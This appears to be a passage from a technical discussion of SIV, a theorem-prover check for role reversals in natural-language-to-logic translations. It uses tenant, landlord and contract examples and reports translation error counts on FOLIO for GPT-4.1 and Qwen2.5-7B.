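Under the axiom, if x is y's parent, then y is not x's parent. For "Anna is the parent of Ben", the trusted formula is Parent(anna, ben). Together with the axiom, it implies ¬Parent(ben, anna), which contradicts the reversed formula, Parent(ben, anna). SIV therefore keeps the reversed formula as a check, and a translation that matches it has the roles reversed.

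Now take the rule that every tenant owes rent to the landlord they rent from, and assume that owing rent is asymmetric:

| Formula | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Rule | ∀x∀y (Tenant(x) ∧ Landlord(y) ∧ RentsFrom(x, y) → OwesRent(x, y)) |
| Reversed rule | ∀x∀y (Tenant(x) ∧ Landlord(y) ∧ RentsFrom(x, y) → OwesRent(y, x)) |
| Asymmetry axiom | ∀x∀y (OwesRent(x, y) → ¬OwesRent(y, x)) |

If no tenant rents from a landlord, nobody meets the conditions of either rule. In logic, such a rule counts as true, so all three formulas can be true together. The prover finds no contradiction, and neither rule implies the other, so SIV discards the reversed rule and has no check that could identify the error. SIV assumes that the things a formula mentions exist, but a tenant and a landlord can both exist without one renting from the other.

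Adding a single case restores the contradiction. Suppose Tom is a tenant, Lara is a landlord and Tom rents from Lara. The rule implies OwesRent(tom, lara) and the reversed rule implies OwesRent(lara, tom), but under the axiom they cannot both be true. To fix a related error, Suo and Emami similarly suggest adding assumptions that guarantee the rule applies to someone.

In a contract, "the Licensee" and "the Licensor" usually each refer to one company, so a translator can treat them as names, which makes the statements easier to translate. Statutes and standard terms that cover every tenant or every employer are harder.

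Legal duties cause a further problem that names don't solve, because many of them can hold in both directions at once. Two companies can indemnify each other, and a landlord may owe a tenant a returned deposit while the tenant owes rent. A checker that treats indemnifying as asymmetric would label a contract with mutual indemnities contradictory.

The prover can still detect the reversal without the axiom, by showing that the original rule doesn't follow from the reversed one. It only has to find a possible world where the reversed rule is true and the original is false, such as one in which Tom rents from Lara, Lara owes Tom rent and Tom owes Lara nothing. SIV's score falls because a reversed translation doesn't imply the trusted formula. When Suo and Emami removed the table of predicates, SIV detected just as many reversals but could no longer name any of them. Detection is enough for an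 NLI test that only checks whether one clause entails another.

All of this depends on a trusted formula, and a reader of a new contract doesn't have one. Even for FOLIO's general sentences, experts confirmed 29 errors in 434 translations by GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, and 16 of the 150 trusted formulas they examined were wrong. If a translation reverses the parties, the prover will confirm the reversed duty. Someone would have to compare the formula with the clause, or check it against a second, independent translation.
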